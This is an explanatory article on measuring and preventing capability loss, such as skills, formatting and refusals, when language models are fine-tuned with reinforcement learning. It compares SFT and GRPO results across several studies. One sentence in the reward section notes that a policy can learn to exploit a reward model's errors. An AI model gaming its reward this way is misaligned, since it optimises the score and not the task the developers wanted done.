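# Preserving a language model's existing capabilities during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

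## What reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes and what can be lost

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses, each response receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful, and since about 2024 they have also used it to improve reasoning about mathematics and code. All of a model's skills share one set of parameters, so an adjustment that improves its algebra can also change how well it translates French or whether it refuses a dangerous request. Preserving existing capabilities means improving the algebra without making the model worse at other tasks.

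### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which often does little more than continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

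Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token objective as before. The model then answers that the capital is Paris. The checkpoint where a reinforcement-learning run begins, called the starting model, can be a base model or one that has been through SFT. The choice affects how much there is to preserve, because a finished chat model has many trained habits that a base model lacks, such as refusing harmful requests.

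In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action, with the response's probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The score, or reward, is either learned or verifiable. A learned reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of several responses a person would prefer. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy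 can learn to exploit its errors. A checking program is harder to exploit, but it works only for tasks where a program can determine whether the answer is right.

One training step then goes as follows. The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy, scores them, and subtracts a baseline, usually the average score for that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size. In symbols, the step follows the policy gradient

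$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a sampled response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, $r$ the reward and $b$ the baseline. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses to a maths problem are correct and that a correct answer earns 1. The baseline is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the step. Practical algorithms also clip each update to limit its size, and many subtract a penalty for departing from a fixed copy of the starting model.

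Without such a penalty, the formula includes only reward on the training prompts. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in the extreme case, a policy rewarded for avoiding toxic text can collapse into producing one nonsensical but non-toxic sequence.

### How far one policy is from another

Two measures of distance recur throughout this subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policies $\pi$ and $\rho$, for a given prompt, is

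$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and its value depends on which policy does the averaging. The "reverse" divergence averages over the trained model's responses, the "forward" divergence over those of the reference policy, which is usually the starting model.

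Take a kind of geometry problem that the reference policy attacks with coordinates 90% of the time and with a classical proof 10% of the time. After training, the shares are 99% and 1%. The reverse divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10), about 0.071 nats. The forward divergence is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01), about 0.144 nats. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event, is simply 0.09 here. If training removes classical proofs altogether, the three measures part company:

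| Trained policy (coordinates / classical proof) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.09 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.105 | infinite | 0.10 |

A policy can completely drop a method it once used in 10% of its responses while its reverse divergence stays small. Training penalties normally use reverse divergence because the trained policy is already generating responses, and averaging the log-ratio over them estimates it directly. Divergence doesn't measure whether the lost method was a valuable skill or a bad habit.

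### Three kinds of capability loss

A fine-tuned model may do worse on a test than its starting model because it has lost the skill itself. In that case, no amount of resampling or rephrasing the prompt will bring back the right answer. People tend to imagine this when they read about "forgetting", but it is the hardest of the possible explanations to establish.

The model may instead still have the skill but rarely use it. Suppose that some geometry problems can be solved only with the classical proof, which always works when the model tries it. If the model tries it in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 81%. If it tries it in only 1%, the chance is about 15%. Single-attempt accuracy has fallen tenfold, yet the model can still solve every one of these problems. This kind of loss can also perpetuate itself during training, because a problem on which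 all the sampled responses fail gives no signal that would restore the method.

A model may also know the answer but present it in a way that the scoring script counts as wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) saw this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they used SFT to teach models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. In the third run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line that the prompt had requested, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Formatting did not explain the whole drop, because the third run had also shifted from answering "true" towards "unknown" on logic questions, which they interpreted as a changed default rather than a lost ability. They concluded that answer format distorts measured accuracy on a translated benchmark like theirs. RLVR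 fixed much of the formatting problem in the model they trained further, cutting the share of responses without the requested line from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows formats and instructions. They fine-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, using SFT and a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their study therefore does not cover RLVR, but one result shows that headline benchmarks can miss large losses elsewhere. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal text gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

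*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) defines forgetting as questions answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. It counts changes from incorrect to correct separately, so that gains don't hide losses. These counts don't identify the cause of the losses, and *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that lost correct answers do not by themselves establish that the underlying knowledge is gone.

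### How the problem came into view

This concern predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks to write melodies and molecular formulas, then used reinforcement learning to reward, for instance, following the rules of music theory. They observed that earlier work of this kind had let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned from data, so they kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised KL divergence from it, a technique known as KL control.

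Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, using rewards learned from human choices. They noted that rewarding positive sentiment without the penalty would lead to incoherent text. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and coherent, and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid, but did not list protecting unrelated skills as a reason.

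Those skills became an issue in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by SFT and then RLHF. People much preferred its responses. On several public benchmarks, however, reinforcement learning had made the model worse, even with a KL penalty in place, and the team called this cost an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would push users towards models that were more capable and less aligned. The scores below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt:

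| Model | SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.75 | 35.27 | 39.93 |
| SFT only | 65.90 | 35.85 | 35.07 |
| With reinforcement learning | 51.95 | 27.78 | 26.58 |
| The same, with pretraining data mixed in | 69.93 | 33.34 | 36.76 |

The SFT row comes from a somewhat different training run than the one that preceded reinforcement learning, so the differences between rows only approximate the effect of each training stage. Still, most of the damage seems to have occurred during reinforcement learning, and mixing in pretraining data undid most of it.

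It is less clear how much of the decline in scores reflects lost skill. The evaluation cut every generated answer at the first line break and, on the two question-answering tests, scored its overlap with a reference answer, which can lower the scores of a model with a chattier style. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, the model fine-tuned with pretraining data scored 15.23, about twelve points below GPT-3's 27.53. Four worked passages shrank the gap to two points, which looks more like a change in how the model answers than an inability to reason over passages. On SQuADv2, however, worked examples barely helped the model fine-tuned without pretraining data, which trailed GPT-3 by about 21 points without them and 18 with them.

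The name RLVR dates from autumn 2024, when Lambert and his co-workers used a short final stage of it to improve the open Tülu 3 models at mathematics and similar skills. The method became famous a few months later through *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which applied it directly to a base model, without SFT, and rewarded only correct answers and a simple format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at general writing and open-domain questions, though it may never have acquired some of these skills, because it started as a base model. DeepSeek then added SFT stages and further rewards to address these problems, which produced R1.

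Reinforcement-learning runs have since grown. R1's took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of what pretraining used, and according to Lambert, single experiments in 2026 can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Several developers now train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model, so they routinely have to keep old skills alongside new ones.

### Safety training and readable reasoning

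During earlier training, a model also learns to refuse to help with weapons and to reason in a language the user can follow. A reward for correct maths answers does not preserve either behaviour, because the checking program looks only at the final number. It gives a clear derivation the same score as one that confusingly mixes two languages if both reach the right answer.

To keep reasoning in one language, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In that model, reasoning became more readable but performance dropped slightly. RL does not always erode a model's use of the target language, though. The models in the Greek study initially produced no Greek reasoning in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek, so users could not read, audit or correct the reasoning. SFT taught the models to reason in Greek, and when Kirouane and Petrocheilos then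 ran RLVR on one of them with a reward for accuracy alone, 98.2% of its reasoning stayed in the right language.

Refusals need their own test for the same reason. The scores that a training team watches every day will show a fall in maths accuracy but not a weakened refusal, which appears only when someone sends the model a harmful request. Thede and colleagues include responses to unsafe prompts among the behaviours they track for drift.

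## Measuring what the model can do before and after training

Before training starts, a team needs to choose held-out problems from the trained task, tests of unrelated skills, and harmful requests that the model should refuse. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, MMLU for broad knowledge, TruthfulQA for popular misconceptions, IFEval for instruction following and HumanEval for short Python programs. These benchmarks include no harmful requests and nothing outside English, so they would have missed a loss like the 16.4% multilingual drop reported in *CapTrack*.

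The team then runs its own tests on the starting model instead of copying published scores. It uses the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and answer parser (the script that extracts the final answer from a response) in every later test. Base models may ignore the requested answer format, which makes it harder to use the same prompts throughout. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* gave base models a few worked examples, solely to teach the format, and gave the other models none. That is reasonable, but part of any difference in score may then come from the prompts. Testing the trained model with both prompts shows how large that part is.

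The sampling temperature controls how random the responses are. At zero, the model always picks its most likely next token. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against using temperature zero to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true/false questions in one token, with success rates that range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, a 51% success rate becomes 100% and a 49% rate becomes 0%. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but averaging over repeated answers can no longer reduce it. A tiny change in the model can also switch a question from always right to always wrong, or the reverse.

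The team repeats the tests at regular intervals during training. A single test at the end would miss skills that the model gained and then lost, and it wouldn't show which earlier checkpoint to go back to.

### Estimating pass@k

Accuracy on one attempt, pass@1, can't distinguish a problem that the model never solves from one that it solves occasionally. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, can. The obvious method is to sample k responses and see whether any is right, but the result is very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead sampled a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed

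$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose 3, and 56 of those contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 0.533. A tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.488. On average, the shortcut comes out too low.

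The estimator requires independent responses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that n must also be large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 responses for values of k up to 100.

For any single problem, pass@k rises and falls with pass@1. The averages can still move in opposite directions. Take two problems that a model solves in 50% and 10% of attempts before training, and in 90% and 0% afterwards:

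| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Sampling temperature also affects pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. Training can change the best temperature, so a comparison at large k is more convincing if it tries several temperatures both before and after training.

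### How large a fall could be chance

If the starting model gets 70% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. A two-point fall to 68% after training could easily be chance. When a report gives only the two averages, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points.

Both models answered the same questions, though, and that information is worth using. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and subtracting the scores question by question removes this shared variation. The standard error then depends on how many answers changed. All three cases below are falls from 350 correct answers to 340:

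| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 points | −3.2 to −0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | −4.1 to +0.1 |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 points | −6.1 to +2.1 |

Only the first case clearly shows a lower average. The third may still matter most to someone who relied on those 60 answers. Reports also differ in how they calculate such losses. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* divides by the number of questions that were initially correct, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* divides by the total number of questions. Twenty lost answers would be 5.7% by the first definition and 4% by the second.

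Some answers change even if training did nothing. If the model solves a question half the time, and one response is sampled before training and one after, the answer goes from right to wrong with probability 0.25. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, an average of one question in six goes from right to wrong by chance. The simplest safeguard is to test the starting model twice and count how many answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

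Some correct answers on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that gets 30% of questions wrong has probably guessed another 10% correctly. If it gets 32% wrong after training, about 3% of all questions (0.10 × 0.32) should go from right to wrong through guessing alone. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* subtracts this amount from the measured share of questions that went from right to wrong, assuming the model guesses evenly among the options and independently each time. If a model always guesses "C" when unsure, both assumptions fail and the correction removes too much.

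The formulas above also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT's score fell, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated responses to the same question also form a group. According to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and grouped comparisons.

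Detecting small losses takes many questions. In Miller's example, question difficulty varies evenly and the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. To detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, a team needs about 969 questions if it can read each success probability directly from the model. With one sampled response per question, the same formula gives about 3,900. Sampling more responses per question helps when questions are scarce. On a 198-question test, going from one response per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5.

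These measurements compare two particular checkpoints, but a claim that one training method preserves more than another also has to account for random variation between training runs. From three runs with different random seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much variation, detecting a 6.3-point difference between methods would take about 11 runs per method, and a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and these were SFT runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Even so, a three-point advantage from one run per method is weak evidence that one method preserves more than the other.

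### Separating gains from losses during a run

With several checkpoints, a team can ask how far the model has slipped from its best performance on each problem. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, define two quantities for this, which they use to show that losses can build up while average accuracy rises. Let $m(q,t)$ be the success rate on problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^\star(q,t)$ the best rate at any checkpoint so far, including the start. Then, averaging over problems,

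$$\text{attained gain}=\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,0)],\qquad \text{unrecovered loss}=\mathbb{E}_q[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,t)].$$

Attained gain minus unrecovered loss is the net change in pass@1. Here is a run on three problems:

| Problem | Start | Best | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
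| Average | 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.167 |

The average improved by 0.10 even though the success rate on problem B halved. Problem C counts as a loss because the model improved on it during training and then fell back to where it began. If only the starting model's abilities matter, the relevant loss is on problem B alone, an average of 0.133. Both figures are worth reporting.

Unrecovered loss is biased upward because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If the model solves a problem exactly half the time at all ten checkpoints, the highest estimate from 16 responses per checkpoint will typically be about 0.69, which looks like a loss of 0.19 where there is none. With 160 responses per checkpoint, the false loss is still about 0.06.

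Shen and colleagues correct for this by randomly splitting the 160 responses at each checkpoint into two halves. They use one half to choose the best checkpoint and the other to estimate its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. They repeat this with 100 random splits. The result tends to understate the true loss, so a clearly positive value is good evidence that the model got worse. Individual estimates can be negative, and the team should keep those in the average because setting them to zero would bring back some of the bias.

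### Comparing two training methods

A method can appear to preserve skills well because it taught the model very little. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found minimal forgetting in Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. But Intellect-2 had also gained almost nothing on the maths tests it was trained for, and the paper conjectures that the model had hardly changed.

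If method A gains 12 points on the new task and loses 3 elsewhere, while method B gains 4 and loses 1, it isn't yet clear which one preserves more. To find out, B can be compared with a version of A that also gains 4 points, perhaps an earlier checkpoint or a run with a lower learning rate.

Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison by training dozens of models with different settings and plotting each one's new-task accuracy against its average score on the unrelated benchmarks. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They kept the models within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them for each method. At a given new-task accuracy, the method whose curve shows a higher benchmark score preserved more of the model's existing capabilities.

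The frontier has the same bias as unrecovered loss because it selects the best of many noisy results, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. The settings that Shenfeld and colleagues list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning, which would, if anything, favor SFT. A team can reduce this bias by choosing the frontier models on half of the test questions and reporting their scores on the other half. An average over unrelated benchmarks can also hide a large loss on one of them, so it is worth drawing a separate frontier for any skill that matters on its own, such as refusals.

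### What KL on the training prompts can stand in for

Running full test suites at every checkpoint takes a lot of time and compute. KL divergence from the starting model is much easier to measure, because it needs no answer key and can use the training prompts. Measuring it on prompts from every earlier skill would be more direct, but nobody can list all those skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on new-task prompts predicts average forgetting across their runs, so it is a reasonable signal for when to run the full tests.

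KL divergence can't replace capability tests, because a harmless change can produce a larger divergence than a serious one. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its answers with "Let's work through this", and the trained model always does. This adds ln(100), or 4.6 nats, to the reverse divergence. Dropping the classical geometry proof completely, as in the earlier example, adds only 0.105. KL on maths prompts also doesn't directly measure how the model now handles a harmful request or a passage of French. A low value makes widespread damage less likely, at least in models like those tested, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds at the largest scales.

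### When a change of format passes for forgetting

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a 3.0-point loss in common sense that appeared in all 12 of the fine-tuned models they checked. When they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, they found a 1.7-point gain instead. Testing 12 models had not revealed the error, because the way the test elicited answers caused the same problem in all of them.

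Their released Qwen model scored 83.3% on Greek maths problems, against 92.9% for its starting model. Among responses that included the requested final answer line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This suggests most of the gap came from missing answer lines, but doesn't prove it. A model may also leave out the line because it got stuck, and discarding those responses would hide a real loss of ability.

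Parsers can also fail when a model answers in an unexpected format. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* describes models trained on code that answered multiple-choice questions with the number in the option rather than its letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Shen and colleagues found that some of the Qwen models they tested wrote nonsense after a finished answer, so they removed everything after the answer before scoring. This is a fair way to test whether the model can solve the problem, but a user would still see the nonsense.

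Better formatting can also hide forgetting. This may be the greater danger in reinforcement learning, because the reward usually depends on a readable final answer. Suppose a model initially solves 80% of problems but formats only 75% of those solutions correctly, so it scores 60%. After training, it solves 70% of problems and formats 98% of those solutions correctly. Its score rises to 68.6% even though it solves fewer problems.

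A fixed length limit can also mislead in either direction, because it cuts off more responses before they reach an answer for whichever model reasons at greater length. In the Greek study, the trained Qwen model's reasoning had a median length of 586 tokens, compared with 1,788 for its starting model. A limit of 1,500 tokens would have cut off more than half of the starting model's reasoning and could have hidden a loss of capability. Greek also needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on these models, so the same limit allows far fewer words in Greek. Reporting the share of each model's responses that hit the limit exposes the problem.

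It is useful to save every response and reread those that were right before training and wrong after it. A more lenient parser or a constrained answer format should recover answers marked wrong only because of their formatting, and drawing many more samples should reveal skills that the model now rarely uses. Answers that stay wrong after these checks are the most likely to reflect a lost skill, although an untried prompt might still recover them.

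## Choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A team that has both good example answers and a program to check answers can teach a new task by SFT or by reinforcement learning. Researchers who compared SFT with RLVR on the same tasks after InstructGPT have mostly found that SFT does more damage to existing capabilities, though in 2026 others showed that better tuning removes much of the difference. Most of InstructGPT's own losses seemed to occur during reinforcement learning, which might suggest that SFT is safer, but those results concern RLHF rather than RLVR.

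### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

In their maths, chemistry and tool-use experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. For SFT, they took maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, and kept only those with correct final answers.

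Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy but lost more on the benchmarks as it improved, most steeply in maths. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick up a can in simulation, where forgetting was measured by how well the model could still open and close drawers. SFT on chemistry questions caused the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

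Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or play Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The team then measured the average change on the other two tasks, competition maths and two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average change elsewhere, in percentage points:

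| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On instruction following, SFT also learned more, which may explain part of its larger loss of existing capabilities. The Countdown results have a different problem, because the released SFT examples contain only answers and no reasoning, as *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) points out. Training on them may have taught the models to answer without reasoning first, which would hurt them on maths too. After this training, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%.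 A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped writing full answers rather than lost every conversational skill.

Forgetting can also build up when a model learns several tasks in turn. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven visual question-answering datasets, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On ScienceQA, SFT first raised accuracy from 90.5% to 95.2%, but it had dropped to 76.1% by the end of the sequence.

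GRPO learned less than SFT on some of these tasks, which may partly explain why it forgot less. On questions about pathology images, it scored 41.3%, against 62.2% for SFT. The learning rate, which scales each parameter update, was also ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning. Another reinforcement-learning method, ReMax, did much worse than GRPO on general knowledge. It lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the prompt asked for reasoning, though it gained a point when the prompt did not.

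### Why a nearby solution might preserve more

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Training language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so they used a small network instead. They trained it to tell even from odd handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

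Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different ways of labelling the digits could be fully correct, much as a maths problem can have many valid solutions. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used two labels for each group. Across roughly 500 checkpoints per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL divergence on the digit images. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models.

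The other candidates did less well on the digit task:

| Quantity, compared with the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
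| Change in internal activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Reverse divergence performed almost as well as forward divergence and is convenient to use because many training runs already log it. On this evidence, a team has little reason to track weight changes instead.

Longer training tends to increase both divergence and forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. A further SFT experiment offers better evidence. For each digit image, the team calculated the distribution closest to the starting network's that contained only correct labels, which keeps the network's relative probabilities for those labels. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" preserved more of the network's existing abilities than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched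 reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same in language models, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting. SFT can therefore preserve old skills well if its examples stay close to what the model would already produce.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved a theorem about why reinforcement learning should end up near the starting model even without a penalty. Suppose the model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 20% of attempts and with a classical proof in 5%, and fails in the other 75%. If training removes only the failures, the model will use coordinates in 80% of attempts and a classical proof in 20%. This policy has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model of any policy that always succeeds, at ln(1/0.25), or about 1.4 nats. SFT on a textbook that contains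 only classical proofs could also produce a policy that always succeeds, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

The proof treats reinforcement learning as two repeated operations: discard the wrong responses from the current policy's distribution, then fit the model to what remains. This converges to the always-correct policy with the least reverse divergence under the following assumptions:

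- The set of possible responses is finite, and each earns 0 or 1.
- The policies that the model can represent form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term.
- Every policy in that family gives every response some probability, and at least one of them always succeeds.
- Each fit is exact, or the fitting errors add up to a finite total.

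Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The proof also assumes a nearly complete fit where real training takes only a small gradient step. The third assumption contradicts itself if any wrong response exists, because a policy that gives every response some probability will sometimes be wrong. The theorem makes more sense as an idealised account of the policy that reinforcement learning tends towards than as a guarantee about a particular run.

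KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation between the two was 0.52. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, SFT on the model's own correct answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a 14.0-point loss on other tasks. SFT on the larger Llama model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

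### Testing the rival explanations

GRPO differs from SFT in more than one respect. It trains on responses that the current model has just written, known as on-policy data, and it makes wrong responses less likely as well as making right ones more likely. To find out which of these protects old skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions with four objectives:

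| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model and trains the model on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to make correct responses more likely relative to incorrect ones. 1–0 Reinforce preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On this task, the protection therefore came from on-policy data and did not depend on negative examples.

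Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty didn't increase forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tested REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward without comparing it to a group average. Models trained with it also forgot little, but they often learned much less. On instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9 elsewhere with REINFORCE, while with SFT it gained 24.2 and lost 5.6. Because the gains differ so much, this case doesn't show that REINFORCE would preserve more than SFT at an equal gain.

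In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues favour another explanation, that SFT makes unnecessary updates which overwrite old skills. GRPO makes no update on a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training the model towards the given answer even if the model already solves the prompt reliably or cannot solve it at all. The researchers describe the explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven, and one of their results seems to conflict with it. When they removed prompts that the model failed in every trial attempt, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though the filter also discarded up to 63% of a task's data.

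Two other experiments make this explanation less convincing. 1–0 Reinforce keeps updating the model on prompts it always solves, yet the model still forgot little. For Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones for two epochs (passes through the data), which excluded any prompt where all five responses failed. Yet after training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when it learned from the larger model's answers.

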